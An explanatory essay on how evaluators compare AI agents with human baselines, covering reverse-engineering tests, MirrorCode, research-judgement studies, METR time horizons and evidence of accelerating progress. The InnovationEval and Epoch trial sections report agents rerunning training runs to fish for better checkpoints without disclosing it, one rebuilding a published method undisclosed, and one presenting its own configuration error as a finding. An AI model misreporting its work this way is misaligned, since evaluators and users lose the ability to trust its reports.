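The choice of agents matters just as much. The frontier group consists of GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini is a much older model and scored only 2.2 on RPC and 3.2 on Secrets. Without it, the group would have averaged 6.7 on RPC, equal to the top ten, and 6.0 on Secrets, ahead of them. GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 4.8 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 each passed the non-inferiority test on both programs when tested individually.

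Those three models were also much faster, averaging about 11 minutes per program. The top ten people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. If Doria and colleagues had compared the models and people by points per minute, which is how they chose the people, the three models would have won easily.

The input given to the agents can also change how they compare with people. In the main test, they had to request parts of the program through a reverse engineering tool. When Doria and colleagues instead gave Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, a readable reconstruction of the whole RPC program at once, its score rose from 3.2 to 6.8, and it too became non-inferior to the top ten people.

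The study indicates that the three best models understood two small programs about as well as a strong group of people did, in much less time. Two programs are too few to show how models and people would compare on reverse engineering in general.

### Tasks too long to baseline

Getting 48 people to spend an hour or so on a program is manageable, but longer tasks quickly become more expensive. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human work behind METR's entire original task set. An informal estimate from early 2026 puts the cost of those attempts at well over a million dollars, or more than $300 an hour.

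That budget pays for 100 attempts, whether or not they succeed. If half of them failed, as with METR's earlier baselines, an evaluator would need about 200 attempts to get two successful times per task, at a cost of up to two million dollars. Going by METR's noise estimates, a task length based on two successful times would still often be off by a factor of two. Recruiting the specialists also takes months, during which new models may make the benchmark too easy.

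Some developers of very long tasks use estimates instead. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours. The paper gives an average of 57.2 hours of "recorded" expert effort per task and a maximum of 320, but a caption describes the same figures as estimates. The paper's main results show how agents' scores rise over time and don't depend on these hours.

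MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, has even longer tasks. An agent must rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code and exactly match the original's output on a large set of tests, some of them hidden. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, interpreters and biology tools. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest would take an engineer weeks to months without AI.

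The best-known result is for gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions by AI models passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI counts as nearly perfect. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks to do the same work.

Nobody timed a person on this task, and estimates of how long one would take range from 80 to 680 hours, assuming a 40-hour week. The agent was therefore between 6 and 49 times as fast. The upper estimate is 8.5 times the lower one, or about three doublings. Because the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an evaluator who used the upper estimate could place the same ability nearly a year later on the trend than one who used the lower.

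METR found that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four, but it could check estimates only on tasks that somebody had finished, and most of those took hours at most. The finding therefore doesn't establish how accurate estimates are for projects of several weeks, where an estimator also has to guess how much time an engineer would lose to wrong designs, hidden bugs and relearning parts of the code.

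MirrorCode's test results are much more reliable than the estimates of how many weeks a person would need. Epoch AI can test whether a rebuilt program works without those estimates, and people can write such a program because they wrote the original. Readers can therefore use the pass rates to compare agents even if the time estimates are badly wrong.

Comparing an agent with the imagined engineer is also difficult because the target programs are open source, and the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the models for memorisation. The models succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they did show signs of having memorised, which suggests that memorised code does not explain most of the results. Epoch AI can't rule out that memorisation helped, and an engineer who had already read gotree's source code might need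 much less than 17 weeks.

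## Open-ended research and work inside AI companies

Epoch AI can check a program that an agent rebuilds for MirrorCode by running it, but people have to judge whether an experiment answers the question behind it or whether a chart is easy to read. On this kind of work, how an agent compares with humans also depends on who the judges are and how much they agree.

### What human graders change

Experts often disagree about the quality of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the leading AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective.

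Noise of that size can reverse a comparison between an agent and a person. Suppose half the variance in scores comes from the papers' quality and half from the reviewers, and a person's paper is one standard deviation better in quality than an agent's. The person's paper scores higher only 76% of the time with one review each, and 92% of the time with four. An evaluator therefore needs several graders per result as well as several people per task, which makes a human baseline even more expensive.

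Some developers have instead submitted agents' papers to ordinary blind peer review. Blind reviewers can't favour human authors, but the developer can choose what to report. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Readers therefore need to know how many papers the developer submitted to interpret a success. The team behind AI Scientist-v2, an agent that writes papers, submitted three to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

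### METR's judgement tasks

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgement. In one task, AI models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Press accounts differ on whether any of the designs were useful. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

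That verdict places the models below a working standard at METR, but it doesn't rank them against people. Many first ideas from experienced researchers would presumably fall below that standard too. To compare the two, researchers would have to propose evaluations under the same conditions as the models, and the same judges would have to score both sets without knowing who wrote which.

The other task allows a more direct comparison because people and models both scored philosophical arguments. The models did worse.

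Comparisons of this kind can be unfair to the model if the reference score is the average of a panel that includes the experts it is compared with. Suppose three equally good experts score an argument with independent errors of variance σ². The expected squared difference between an expert's score and the panel average is σ²(1 − 1/3), because the average includes that expert's score. For an equally good model whose score is not in the average, it is σ²(1 + 1/3), which is twice as large. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing each expert with the average of the others, and the model with averages of the same number of experts.

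In an earlier evaluation, in June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. On a more open-ended research task, though, the model showed weak judgement about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

### Agents graded by the authors of the same research

Kirgis and colleagues designed what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from a strong paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

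They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about TabPFN, a model for data in tables, and how to detect when new data differ from the data a model has seen before. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented GPUs and access to the open web.

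| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. This surprised the study's 11 collaborators, nine of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

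The agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them quickly after the first setbacks and settled on weaker claims. In the personas run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five. In the TabPFN run, the agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, and when they failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that inference "a huge leap".

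Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers caught many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw mostly the same failures. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for its main experiments. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, although a fault in OpenClaw did reset the sessions 14 times in one run and five times in the other.

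The reviewers were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement of AI is near. But even if the reviewers had given each paper one more point, the scores would have been 3 and 2 out of 6, still in the lower half of the scale.

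The grades are evidence of what the agents do badly, but they can't show how the agents rank among researchers. The study compares the agents with people who spent months on a project strong enough for Kirgis and colleagues to select. Nobody gave another researcher the same question, six days and $3,000. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so an ordinary researcher would probably have failed under those conditions too.

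### Rediscovering a published method

A numerical target leaves graders less discretion. For InnovationEval, Epoch AI asked agents to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned to predict text. It compared their results with those of SDPO, a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the main test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

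The score is normalised so that a strong existing method is at 0% and SDPO is at 100%. Assessed generously, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results at similar training times and left out improvements that didn't come from the method itself, the share fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from existing methods the model had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

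People still had to read the agents' work closely to reach these figures, because an evaluator who trusted the write-ups would have credited both agents with an invention. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the better results, which can make even a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

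Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Coming up with the idea is therefore only part of the difficulty.

The human standard in InnovationEval is also much higher than a typical researcher's result, because SDPO is a published success and the test leaves out other people's failed projects. A score of 15% shows that an agent fell far short of one good paper, but not whether it did better or worse than the median researcher would with 3,000 GPU-hours. Fable 5's result needs a further caveat because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

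### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

One test from October 2026 points the other way. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from their results on a problem chosen for it. The model proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 GPU or 120 hours of elapsed time.

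Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks, with at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. This is a higher standard than typical expert performance, because with about three people per task, a typical expert would match the best attempt only a third of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline with a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, meaning it needed about 43% as much experimental compute to reach the same score. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The average expert run cost about 30 times as much as the model's.

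The multiplier is a ratio of computing, though it is easy to misread as a ratio of quality. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.10 each time the computing doubles. A model that scores 0.12 higher with the same computing then has a multiplier of 2^1.2, or 2.3. If the expert gained only 0.05 per doubling, the same lead of 0.12 would give a multiplier of 5.3. Small differences in score therefore produce large multipliers when extra computing no longer helps experts much.

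This choice of scale also changes the apparent speed of progress. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Sherburn finds no such acceleration on final normalised scores, with a doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

The results of TasteVal and the shadow evaluations are compatible. TasteVal's agents worked on a fixed problem and had a score to show whether they were making progress. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had to decide what would count as a good answer, which was what they did worst. But TasteVal makes it hard to argue that agents lack research judgement in general. The shadow evaluations also tested older agents, and nobody has published one of Opus 5.5.

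### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 realistic tasks of the kind its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. For each task, graders used a rubric listing what a human employee's work would have to get right.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the rubric items. Epoch AI would hand over a task at a score of 100%, and it would have rejected or sent back all of these results if a person had submitted them.

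An agent can have a high average rubric score even when almost none of its work is fit for use. If a task's rubric has ten items and the agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. To produce fully acceptable work half the time, it would need a 93% chance on each item. Real items are related, so the true numbers will differ, but a rise in the average score from 65% to 80% might still leave staff with nearly as much to correct.

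The models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the tested models' answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about those models.

Epoch AI removed one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that agents do well keeps the average score down as agents improve. Adding one task scored at 100% to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to only 68%, so the number of tasks removed may be a better sign of progress than the average score.

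The 100% mark is an employer's standard, which Epoch AI's staff presumably don't meet on every first draft either. The trial therefore shows whether Epoch AI can use the agents' work as it stands, but not how the agents rank among its employees. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again tested six models, and none met the standard.

### Delegated work at OpenAI

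AI companies have far more data of this kind, because their researchers give agents real tasks every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how often agents finish such tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's success rates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The overall rate can therefore change when researchers delegate different tasks, even if the agents don't improve. For example, if monitoring rose from 40% to 60% of tasks and the rest were inference code, the overall rate would rise from 47% to 57%.

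The tasks that researchers give to agents change over time. In September, an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), described agents as taking on increasingly complex tasks. If researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, success rates understate the progress. But researchers probably avoid delegating work they expect an agent to get wrong, which makes the rates higher than they would be on a random sample of the company's tasks.

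OpenAI also reports its rates without a human success rate for comparison. Researchers don't finish every four-hour task in four hours, and some of their experiments never work. An agent that finishes 46% of such tasks is closer to replacing a researcher who finishes 70% of them than one who finishes 95%.

Agents and humans also have unequal budgets. Udinmwen reports that coding agents cost as much as $23,000 a day for some researchers. That would pay for about 150 hours of human work at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for speedrun contributors.

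These rates give rough time horizons, because two success rates determine both unknowns in METR's logistic curve, the 50% horizon h and the slope β. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October the odds of success were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, at 2.8 hours and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, at 5.7 hours. Doubling the length therefore multiplied the odds by 0.63, which gives β = 0.66. The same calculation for March gives β = 1.0.

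| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are fragile because they lie far outside the range of the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

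The October curve also helps to interpret OpenAI's September claim that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the curve continues beyond eight hours, an agent would finish about 17% of tasks that take a person three working days. An agent could therefore complete some tasks of that length, but not reliably.

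### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam finds 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between benchmark and in-house horizons at 80% success, using OpenAI's data and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The original version of *AI 2027*, an influential scenario for rapid AI progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about what agents can do. This probably doesn't follow, because an hour in METR's data is unlikely to be the same unit as an hour inside a company, and the two sets of tasks are unlikely to have been equally possible to complete.

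METR's task times come from newcomers, who took between five and 18 times as long as the maintainers on a few issues from METR's own code. If OpenAI's and Google's times come from their own staff, a task that takes one of them 12 minutes might take one of METR's baseliners between one and 3.6 hours, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. The ratio of newcomers' time to staff's time could be quite different at these companies.

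As Naam's critics have objected, some real tasks are impossible because the idea behind them is wrong or the instructions leave out something essential. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85 = 0.94), which it can do only on shorter tasks. On a curve with β = 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon by 90% but the 50% horizon by only 45%.

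The gap is smaller at 50%. The implied in-house horizon for October is 2.2 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about a work week. If OpenAI's researchers were mainly using that model, the two differ by a factor of 18. A difference between newcomers' hours and staff hours could account for much of this gap.

Together, these two differences could explain more than the whole gap at 80%, so the size of that gap is weak evidence that METR has overestimated agents on the tasks it uses.

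Forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of task a company can delegate depend most on whether the gap between benchmarks and in-house work is stable. A constant 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, so at METR's rate of one every 3.6 months, in-house work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half. A growing gap would make the delay longer each year. Naam argues that the gap is growing, pointing out that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

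OpenAI's rates partly support this. METR's trend implies that the benchmark horizon grows 3.8 times over seven months. OpenAI's in-house 50% horizon grew 2.6 times between March and October, so the gap between the two widened by about half. The in-house 80% horizon grew only 1.3 times, so that gap roughly tripled if the benchmark's 80% horizon kept pace with the trend. Some of the widening may come from researchers handing over harder tasks, or from a fixed share of tasks that can't be done, which would limit the 80% horizon however good the agents became. OpenAI could separate these explanations by having its researchers redo a random sample of the failed tasks.

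Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

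## What the rise from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes (about 5 hours) for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes (about 12 hours) for Opus 4.6. This is an increase by a factor of 2.45, or one doubling every two months. On the same task set, METR's trend for earlier models was a doubling every 131 days measured from 2023, and every 89 days measured from 2024.

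### Four tasks behind much of the rise

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. When METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The table shows the public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not already passed every time:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 success | Opus 4.6 success |
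|---|---|---|
| Finetune GPT-2 (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
| Rust scaffolding (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling law (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
| Fix embedding (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| Which does worse (HCAST) | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by at most 10%. If the same was true of Opus 4.5, the horizon on private tasks grew by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Over two and a half months, a horizon that doubles every 131 days would grow by a factor of 1.5, and one that doubles every 89 days would grow by a factor of 1.8. Under this assumption, Opus 4.6 was roughly on trend or slightly below it on private tasks.

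Four tasks out of 228 can matter this much because few tasks are long and the success curve is shallow. With a slope of β = 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon passes 56% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 7.2-hour horizon passes 48%. The gains on the four RE-Bench tasks add up to 286 percentage points. Spread over the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, they raise the average success rate by about nine points, roughly the difference between the two horizons. (METR's actual fit uses all the tasks and gives less weight to each task in a large family, so this is only a rough check.)

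Pass marks can also make the improvement on a single task look larger than it was. Suppose an agent's normalised RE-Bench scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the pass mark is 0.8. If the agent's average score rises from 0.65 to 0.95, its pass rate rises from 7% to 93%.

METR asked Anthropic about the jump, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised information about RE-Bench. METR considers the high scores legitimate and notes that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation tasks in general.

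Anthropic's other results also show fast progress on optimisation. The company has each new model try to speed up some training code, and Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The RE-Bench gains are as relevant as any others to someone who wants faster code, but the rise on private tasks is probably a better measure of general software ability.

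### How uncertain the 12 hours is

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval reaching 98 hours, according to the newsletter Natural 20. In March, METR removed a mistaken penalty on steep curves from its code, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. The penalty tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, so it exaggerated progress. Removing it reduced the ratio of Opus 4.6's horizon to Opus 4.5's from about 2.7 to 2.45.

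Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post by Cotra, gives the 95% interval around 12 hours as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's alternative calculations for Opus 4.6 also differ a lot:

| Method | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12.0 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Standard curve, corrected for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Same slope for every model | 8.4 hours | 5.8 hours |
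| Same slope, corrected for noise in human times | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

Opus 4.6's 5.3 hours in the table is close to Opus 4.5's published 4.9 hours, but the same changes of method might lower Opus 4.5's figure too, so the improvement may be larger than this gap. A fair comparison would apply the changes to both models.

The two models' confidence intervals overlap widely, which makes the difference between them look less certain than it is. METR calculates each interval independently, although both models attempted the same tasks. If a random sample contains unusually hard tasks, both horizons fall, and their ratio changes less than either one. METR could get an interval for the ratio by repeatedly drawing a random sample of tasks, using the same sample for both models, and recalculating the ratio.

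Results on individual tasks don't depend on the shape of the curve. According to the Planned Obsolescence post, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. That is strong evidence that it could do some very long tasks, even if its horizon was well below 12 hours.

### Other causes of a sudden rise

An evaluator should check whether the budget changed before crediting a rise to a better model. Keeping the best of several runs raises an agent's percentile, as on RE-Bench. A higher limit on time or text could lengthen a model's time horizon, because it helps most on the long tasks that determine a strong model's result. Running both models with the same budget removes these effects from the comparison.

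The scaffold and the software that manages the runs can have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose 34% when METR switched systems. A change that large couldn't produce the whole rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but it could account for much of the rise on private tasks. An evaluator can test for this effect by running the old model in the new scaffold. METR's *Notes* list a February 2026 study that measured horizons with Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models.

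Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. Anthropic's statement covers only the public tasks, and a company could truthfully make it after training a model on thousands of other optimisation problems, which are attractive for training because a program can grade them. The resulting skill would be real, but might not extend to work without a measurable score. The best way to find out is to test the model on new tasks of a different kind.

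Luck also matters when there are few tasks, especially if readers pick out the largest jump among many releases. If every model's measured horizon contains some random error, the largest jump probably comes from a pair in which the old model was unlucky or the new one lucky. An evaluator can leave out one group of tasks at a time to see how much the result depends on each. Removing the public tasks greatly lowered Opus 4.6's result, which is a good reason to report the figures with and without them.

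### How percentile ranks distort progress

Percentile ranks can make steady progress look sudden even when the tasks, budget and scaffold stay the same, because most people are close to the middle of the range of skill. If skill in the reference group follows a normal distribution, an agent z standard deviations above the mean has the percentile rank

PR = 100 × Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose each new version of an agent gains exactly one standard deviation:

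| Agent's skill, in standard deviations from the mean | Percentile rank | Points gained | People still ahead, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3 | | 97,725 |
| −1 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 84,134 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 34.1 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 34.1 | 15,866 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 13.6 | 2,275 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 2.1 | 135 |

The agent improves at a constant rate, but its percentile rises slowly at first, jumps from the 16th to the 84th in two versions, and then levels off. The jump occurs because most people score in that range, and the percentile levels off because few people are left to overtake.

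Percentiles distort improvement because the same small gain in skill adds fewer points the further an agent is from the median. If skill is normally distributed, the percentile rises at a rate of 100 × φ(z) points per standard deviation, where z is the agent's distance from the median in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve there. That is 40 points at the median, 24 at one standard deviation above it and 5 at two. An agent that moves from the 98th percentile to the 99th has gained 0.27 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.25 gained by one that moves from the 50th to the 60th.

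The plateau begins earlier when the reference group is small. An agent at the 84th percentile of all experts has an 18% chance of beating all ten experts in a randomly chosen group. If it does, its measured percentile is 100 and can't rise even if the agent improves.

Human scores on long tasks are often far from normally distributed. They cluster at zero on RE-Bench and near the top score in some Kaggle contests, and an agent's percentile jumps when it passes a cluster. Plotting the human scores would show readers where the clusters are. An evaluator can also convert percentiles back into standard deviations, but equal steps on that scale represent equal differences in skill only if skill is normally distributed, which can't be determined from a ranking.

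### Whether any scale has equal units

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI capability. To say that one model was a bigger advance than another, or that progress is speeding up, an evaluator needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement. Temperature in degrees is such a scale, but a test score usually isn't, since someone who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four.

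IQ has the same weakness. In classical tests, psychologists rank people by their scores and then assign numbers so that the results follow a normal curve. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition, but nobody has shown that they are equal differences in intelligence.

Lewis uses Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to show a problem with time horizons. If capability were proportional to the 50% horizon, the 426 minutes added by this minor version change would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI, which had brought the horizon to 293 minutes with Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same rise is 1.3 doublings, compared with about six from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. This seems more sensible, but the data don't prove that each doubling is an equal step in capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI.

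Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in the horizon may reflect human completion times rather than how AI improves. The time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about six percentage points in the share of tasks solved. If a model gained six points every few months, its share of tasks solved would rise steadily while its horizon grew exponentially.

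The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use human completion times, but it depends on another assumption, that a logistic curve relates a model's ability to its benchmark scores. Other curves fit the scores about as well and give different distances between models. Benchmark designers also write new tests to separate the models of their day, so the tests used to measure ability change as the models do.

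One reply is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so an agent that can do tasks twice as long could be worth twice as much. Lewis agrees with this in principle, but points out that METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers ranged only from about −20% to +20% while horizons rose from one hour to five.

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because people care about money directly, but these measures can also mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, as 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. But combined growth can speed up even if each company's growth rate stays constant. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If OpenAI starts with ten times Anthropic's revenue and grows 3.5-fold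 each year while Anthropic grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

Lewis's argument is convincing against statements such as "Opus 4.6 is 2.45 times as capable", but weaker against forecasts. If the logarithm of the horizon has risen steadily for years, the trend can help predict which tasks the next model will complete, whether or not each doubling is an equal gain in ability. Lewis also accepts that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better.

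### Evidence that progress has sped up

One release above the trend can't establish an acceleration, so evidence of faster progress has to come from a longer series of releases. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. These changes came more than a year before Opus 4.6 and roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

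Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally by fitting several curves to the early part of each series and checking how well they predicted later results. On the Epoch index, METR's horizon and a set of maths benchmarks, two straight lines usually described the data best, with progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models. A fourth measure, built from the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools, rewards skills that companies had not targeted. WeirdML also had only about a year of data before reasoning models.

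Lewis thinks a change in the tests could explain part of the acceleration. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test maths and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. METR's longer tasks may also separate models more sharply than its shortest ones. On a task with ten steps in a row, a model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes 35% of the time, and one that completes each step 95% of the time finishes 60% of the time. The same improvement therefore counts for more on long tasks, so measured progress would speed up as models reached them. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, but the possibility means that Epoch's index and METR's horizon are not fully independent confirmation of each other.

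METR's assessment of Anthropic covers the period since October 2025, so it includes Opus 4.6. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

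The main public evidence of an acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, which would mean that AI assistance alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

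Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Still, the assessment is more independent than a company's own account, and METR published the wide range of results along with its central estimate.

The blogger nostalgebraist explains the assessment's data differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, pointing out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-time speed-up from training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This would also fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers.

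Another possibility is a one-off jump with Mythos, the family of larger models that Anthropic introduced after Opus. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a jump alone could explain the public models' results but not those of the unreleased models in METR's data.

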